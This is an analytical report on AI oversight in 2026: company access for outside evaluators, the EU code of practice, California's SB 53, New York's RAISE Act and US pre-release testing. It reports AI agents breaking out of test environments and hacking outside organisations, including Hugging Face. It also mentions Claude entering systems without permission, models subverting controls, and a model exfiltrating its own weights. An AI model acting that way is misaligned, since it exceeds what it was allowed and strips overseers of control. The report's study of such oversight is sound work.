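Anthropic found some weaknesses because it had to prepare documents for other people. It discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons while writing its August report, or at least before publishing it, and disclosed the gap there. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives another example. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude got into outside computer systems without permission. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet analysed anything, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

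### Terms of access

For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. After the company's feedback, METR clarified some wording and made a minor improvement to its methodology, but kept all its conclusions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed the company to giving outside evaluators greater access that would be ongoing and "employee-like", and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised the same on 12 September.

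Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can still require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

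OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Goodfire will study the signals inside models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

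| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Whatever the agreed task requires |
| Control over publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential material, and requests for delay |

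OpenAI's terms are weaker than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Even a narrow task can be useful. For example, Transluce could show in six weeks that an important test misses deception, though it could not conclude from that test alone that OpenAI's models are safe.

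Payment creates less of a conflict of interest in outside reviews at Anthropic than in ordinary auditing, where the client pays the auditor. METR took no payment for its study of research acceleration, although Anthropic supplied free model usage. METR had also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing a company's goodwill would do it less financial harm than it would a small contractor, but METR could not replace the access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes.

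### What the companies can still withhold

METR's study of acceleration was its most revealing review and also its most heavily redacted. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Heavy redaction may become more common as assessors get better access, because they will see more information that companies want to keep secret.

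Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable in a report about dangerous acceleration, because describing what made Anthropic faster could help its rivals do the same. The redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and an outside reader cannot tell which motive mattered more for a given redaction.

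METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights prevent a company from presenting a partial report as complete, but they don't let anyone check the missing analysis. Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to check it. In her view, companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for an auditor to verify, so assessors should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge both the assessors and the companies.

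Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the whole arrangement is unsound. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei had compared the plan to supervisors who work inside banks, but they answer to the state and a bank cannot send them away.

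METR's later reviews are some evidence that it assesses Anthropic independently. It published findings that Anthropic's misalignment case was inadequate and that the company's public account of the acceleration was less informative than it should have been. But in all of the Risk Report reviews described here, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether a company would keep an assessor that said its best model was too dangerous to use.

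Governments could read evidence that is too sensitive to share with competitors, but neither company's arrangement relies on them to do so. At OpenAI, the unredacted reports go to the board's safety and security committee. METR's president and Apollo Research's chief executive have testified to the US Senate, which gives senators an expert's account without the underlying data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Some members of Congress have proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where their access would not depend on the company's consent.

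## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose AI developers in broad terms, and a code of practice describes in detail how they can meet them. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, and access to their models, to enforce the Act.

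### The duty and the code

Under Article 53 of the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for models at or near the frontier. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

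The code's transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

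The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a signatory can withdraw at any time. The company would still have to obey the Act, whereas a company that abandoned the White House commitments had no underlying legal duty to meet.

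### Who wrote it and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, to lead the drafting. The experts spent nine months on the code and revised it in response to comments from developers, civil society groups and other experts. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article. The Commission published the final version late, on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties took effect.

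The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others do not build frontier models, so the safety chapter hardly affects them. The chapter could matter a lot for Mistral AI, which had published no safety framework by the Seoul deadline. As a signatory, Mistral must write one if it develops a model with systemic risk.

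xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires. Google signed despite similar worries that the rules would slow AI development in Europe. No Chinese developer is on the list.

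### From framework to decision

CSET described the safety chapter as the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The first of the chapter's ten commitments is to write a safety framework. In the framework, a company defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

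When the company changes its framework, it must record what it changed and why. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and list any times the company did not follow it. These rules address a problem that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' own frameworks, where some promises became weaker without clear justification.

The company then identifies the risks of a particular model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. The code's examples include discrimination and damage to democratic processes. The company must also write scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

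To analyse these risks, the company tests the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It also gathers other evidence, such as past incidents and interviews with experts, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. After release, it normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It usually cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

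The company then decides whether to proceed with the model, a decision that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls "go/no-go". The company's risk tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin to allow for errors in its tests and possible failures of its safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary.

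This clause makes no exception for competitive pressure, whereas Anthropic's policy lets the company go ahead in some cases because a rival is close behind. But each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. A signatory might try to include its rivals' behaviour in its criteria. It would then have to convince the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, that the overall risk was still acceptable.

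The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The code gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering a model's output or releasing the model to vetted users first, but lets the company choose which to use.

### Where the code is specific

The clause on protecting model weights is much more precise than most voluntary commitments. The White House signatories promised to keep weights in a secure environment, without saying whom they had to keep out. Signatories of the code must plan for attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If the attack lasted five months, they could spend

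€1,000,000/(10 × 5) = €20,000

per person per month. The attackers also start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. An outside assessor could hire a team like this and find out whether it gets the weights.

The company must also guard against insiders, including senior managers and an AI model that copies its own weights out of storage. It has to plan for attacks by foreign governments only if it expects them. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

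The code is much less specific about how much risk is acceptable. A company may express its risk estimate as a probability and an amount of damage, or just as "moderate" or "critical". The code sets no maximum, so each signatory chooses its own risk tolerance, as a company using the NIST framework does. An outsider could test the security of two signatories' model weights against the same standard, but not the risks they accept.

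### What the AI Office receives

For each model, the company writes a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning invalid. It also includes all relevant test results, the limitations of the safeguards, and a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

One useful requirement is that the company must include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose that a fault in the test spoils 20% of the answers. The chance that at least one of five examples shows it is

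1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

but if the fault affects only 2%, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Five examples can therefore reveal a badly flawed test but will usually miss a rare problem. The AI Office can ask for more.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
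| Model report | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A summary, under the same condition |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval, and generally at least every six months for the company's most capable models | A summary of the update, under the same condition |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing |

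The AI Office gets the framework without redactions, and companies may redact model reports only where national security law requires it. Officials could therefore read evidence that a company withholds from the public to protect its commercial secrets. But they do not approve models in advance, so a company can send its report on the day of release and start selling the model before anyone at the AI Office has read it.

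Another commitment in the code covers who makes decisions inside the company. A company can meet it partly by having an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development. The remaining commitments cover serious incidents and record-keeping.

### Powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

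The Commission can now request information (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) explains in the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Corrective measures can include restricting a model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The two limits are equal at a turnover of

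€15 million/0.03 = €500 million

so the percentage determines the maximum for any larger company. One with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. A regulation that took effect on 10 August governs the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that it covers how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

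The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety in June 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

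### The Commission's questions to developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission asked how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

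OpenAI and Anthropic attracted special attention because AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews broke the news on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Five days earlier, the Commission had convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

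On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could begin in December or be delayed until January, and that officials want to know whether the agents hacked any organisations based in the EU. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

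Those requests make it harder for a company to decide what officials see. But Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, argues that the requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the two cases outside the Act, since both happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market.

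The Commission says that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The code reflects the same view, and its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage risks throughout development. The two companies therefore cannot easily claim that they did not know what the Commission expected. But a voluntary code cannot give the Commission a power that the Act withholds, so their agreement alone does not settle what the Commission can legally enforce.

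The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that hacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the developer could reply that it had planned a test in a closed environment, and that an accident does not turn the test into a real-world one.

The unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is strongest if the company already sells the model in the EU or later does, because it then has to justify the model's safety to the AI Office, and weakest if the company only ever uses the model internally. A model used only internally could also escape and attack a European hospital, so the exemption leaves a serious gap if the lawyers are right.

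Even a clear victory in court might not give the Commission an effective remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit suggests that regulators specify safeguards, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved its safety problems, and check whether companies keep their promises under the code.

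### Too heavy or too weak

The complaint about legal uncertainty is partly justified. Signatories must often match the "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A company that signs today cannot know what that standard will require in two years, and even if it follows the whole code, the AI Office may still find that it broke the law. A fixed list of tests would be more predictable, but models could soon outgrow it, as Anthropic's models outgrew the company's tests of research ability. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years and can issue guidance in the meantime.

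The drafters partly agreed with the companies about the burden. They wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but expected that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for developers to contest the presumption of systemic risk. The code already lets small companies write less detailed model reports, and developers can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

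Other critics objected that the drafts became weaker. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version requires companies to analyse the four risks on the compulsory list fully in every case. Companies also have to consider such risks as those to fundamental rights and democracy, but need to analyse them fully only if they conclude that the risks are systemic.

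The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped key performance indicators, which would have set measurable targets, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. It had 16 commitments on systemic risk, compared with ten in the final text. The lower number is weak evidence that the code became less demanding, because the drafters combined some commitments. But the final text does seem to weaken protection for staff who report risks, which had its own commitment in the third draft and is now only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. The drafters acknowledged that legal protection for whistleblowers was incomplete and recommended a dedicated channel, which the AI Office has since opened.

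### Documents and conduct

The code has had some effect on what companies write. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to explain how it meets European law. In their international review, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though the Seoul commitments could also explain why many of them did so.

The code did not immediately stop companies from weakening their frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind both published less specific versions within eleven weeks of the code's release. The code requires companies to record their reasons for such changes but not always to publish them, so both companies may have explained theirs to the AI Office.

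There is much less evidence that the code changed what companies do. The agents that hacked other organisations belonged to two signatories, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident. The code did not prevent these failures, though there might have been more without it. The AI Office is best placed to find out whether the code made a difference, because it can compare companies' reports over time and ask whether a risk tier ever led a company to delay or restrict a model. It could publish the number of such cases without revealing any company's secrets.

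## California's law requiring companies to publish and follow a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to write and publish its own framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. A company that signs the European Union's code has to convince the AI Office that the risks it accepts are acceptable, but no California agency makes that judgement.

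*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safeguards because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. That evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

### Which companies and which dangers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, and only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must publish a short report with each new model, but the Act's penalty clause does not apply to them.

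The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If better training methods let a company build an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, the Act would not cover it. The legislature foresaw this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The framework needs to cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed a thousand users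 one at a time would probably fall outside this definition.

### What the framework must contain

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the company reviews all of these before releasing a model. It must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, which gives documents such as the NIST framework an indirect role in the law.

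The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses any. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final text does not require them.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, whereas the EU code often lets a company give its reasons only to the AI Office. Under the California law, Google DeepMind would now have to publicly explain a revision like its 2025 one, which replaced a numerical example with "historical rates", if the change counted as material.

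With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside assessors were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, which could help the attorney general in a later investigation.

### Models that only the company uses

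SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, which must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that a company never sells.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They do this every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries because the Act exempts them from California's public records law. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the final amendments removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

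### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has broken its framework. The Act prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what the company has done about it.

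If the employee shows that retaliation was probably a factor in a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That standard is demanding, but few people benefit from it because the Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an ordinary product team who noticed that a filter was off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

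Late amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The criticism is fair where companies use contractors to test models, since they may be the first to see a failure.

### A broken promise in court

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The legislature cut it from $10 million during the final amendments. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is

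$1 million/$20 billion = 0.005%

of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. Several violations would cost more, but the Act doesn't specify whether, for example, a month without a safeguard is one violation or thirty.

Suppose a framework contains the following promise. If a model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a set of laboratory steps relevant to biological weapons, the company will put a filter on the model's answers before release. The company tests a new model on 80 people. Of the 40 who have only internet search, 8 complete the steps, and of the 40 who also have the model, 15 do. The ratio is

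(15/40)/(8/40) ≈ 1.9

so the company concludes that the model is just below the threshold, and releases it without the filter.

The attorney general sues. The state can easily show that the company is a large developer, that the framework applied to this model and that the filter was missing. But it also has to prove that the model reached the threshold. In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, and here the best evidence slightly favors the company. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.9, so the model may have made no difference or almost quadrupled the success rate. The state could commission its own trial with 800 people, but if the success rates stayed the same, the interval would still run from about 1.5 to 2.4.

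This gives a company with a dangerous model some incentive to test it badly. A promise to apply the filter unless the company's tests ruled out a doubling would remove that incentive. The state could then prove the breach from the company's own results, because the interval extends well above 2. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to bear the burden of proof for much the same reason.

Now suppose the framework says that the company "may consider" a filter when a model reaches the threshold. This time, 32 of the 40 people with the model succeed. The ratio is 4, and even the low end of the interval is above 2, so nobody disputes that the model reached the threshold. The company again releases it without a filter. The state can prove all these facts and still lose, because the framework allowed the company to release the model without one.

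The attorney general could still make two weaker arguments. One is that a framework this vague does not describe how the company applies safeguards, so the company failed to publish a compliant document. The other is that the company misled the public, perhaps by advertising that all its dangerous models had filters. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

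A company therefore takes less legal risk if it promises less, and most of the twelve frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored already used discretionary wording for significant actions. The rule on revisions slightly discourages companies from weakening their promises, since a company that changes "will" to "may consider" has to defend the change publicly. But a company writing its first framework can start with "may consider". Singer and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

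### The first complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required further safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

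OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

Unlike in the hypothetical case, the two sides agreed that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold, but they disagreed about what the company had promised to do next. A company that can settle such questions itself on the day of release has a good deal of control over its legal duties, though a court would not have to accept its reading. The attorney general is not publicly known to have acted on this complaint.

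### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under the Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

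Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies".

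That accusation resembles a breach of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the state could use SB 53 to support its case. The state is also asking for an injunction, which the older laws allow, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more to the company than a $1 million fine.

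No court has ruled on the allegations yet. The state also claims that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had earlier told TechCrunch it was reviewing the attack with outside advisers and would give authorities a technical report, then publish its findings.

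### What companies have rewritten

OpenAI has published two frameworks, the Frontier Governance Framework and the older Preparedness Framework. The Act defines a framework broadly enough that both might count. If the two conflict, a court may have to decide which one the company can be fined for breaking.

OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework after the Hugging Face attack, which is a more likely cause of the rewrite than SB 53. The company has asked California to toughen a law it once opposed. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing does not show that the Act influenced the decision, but the Act makes it riskier for a company to leave a public promise in place if it may be unable to honour it.

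### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

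New York's revised frontier AI law "closely tracks" California's SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says that large frontier developers must implement, publish and follow a framework. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later violations.

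The most important difference between California's law and New York's may be the regulator. New York gives its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules as well as enforce the law. The department might use that power to specify how precise a framework has to be, which could leave companies less room for wording such as "may consider". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

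### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the order is meant to avoid "50 discordant" state standards.

The order cannot repeal a state law. Either agencies have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress has to override it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

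The order has not stopped states from passing frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and the amended version three months later, and California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November. New York also copied much of California's text, which weakened the argument that state laws are inconsistent, at least for frontier developers. The order may still have discouraged other states from acting, but that effect would be hard to measure.

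SB 53 leaves the federal government two ways to limit it. First, the Act gives way to any federal law that preempts it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Second, the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a contract that a developer could not fulfill while obeying SB 53 would limit the Act without a new law.

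## The US government's 2026 framework for testing models before release

In 2026 the federal government asked companies for early access to their models under a framework that it has kept secret. California and New York require companies to publish their plans for managing risk.

### Voluntary testing since 2024

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a federal centre test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and many other leading labs had followed by May 2026. The centre, part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute when OpenAI signed its testing agreement in August 2024. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies took part voluntarily, so the centre could not stop a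 release if a model tested badly.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House then drafted an order with a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web, but President Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on 2 June makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

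### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a test and an accompanying voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They are required only to consult NIST, although its centre had already been testing models for two years.

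The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Close cases will need judgement. If the benchmark had 200 hacking tasks and the threshold were 60%, a model that solved 57% of them would have a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, of

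57 ± 1.96 × √(57 × 43/200) ≈ 57 ± 7

and its true ability could lie on either side of the threshold.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's definition. The EU's code requires companies to assess the risks of biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation as well as cyberattacks.

Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Many news reports count the 30 days back from public release instead. O'Brien, for example, wrote for the Associated Press that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release".

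The two readings can give start dates a month apart. If a company plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the order allows government access to begin on 1 September, 61 days before the public gets the model. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, government access would begin on 2 October, a day after the partners got the model. The order also sets no limit on how long partners may have a model before the public does.

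The developer and the government choose the partners together. Partners can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers can use it to find the same flaws. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might get access to covered models. How much this helps depends on the length of the head start. If a new model finds 1,000 flaws in hospital software and engineers can repair 40 a day, a head start of 12 days leaves

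1,000 − 12 × 40 = 520

flaws open on the day of public release. With 25 days, the engineers could repair them all.

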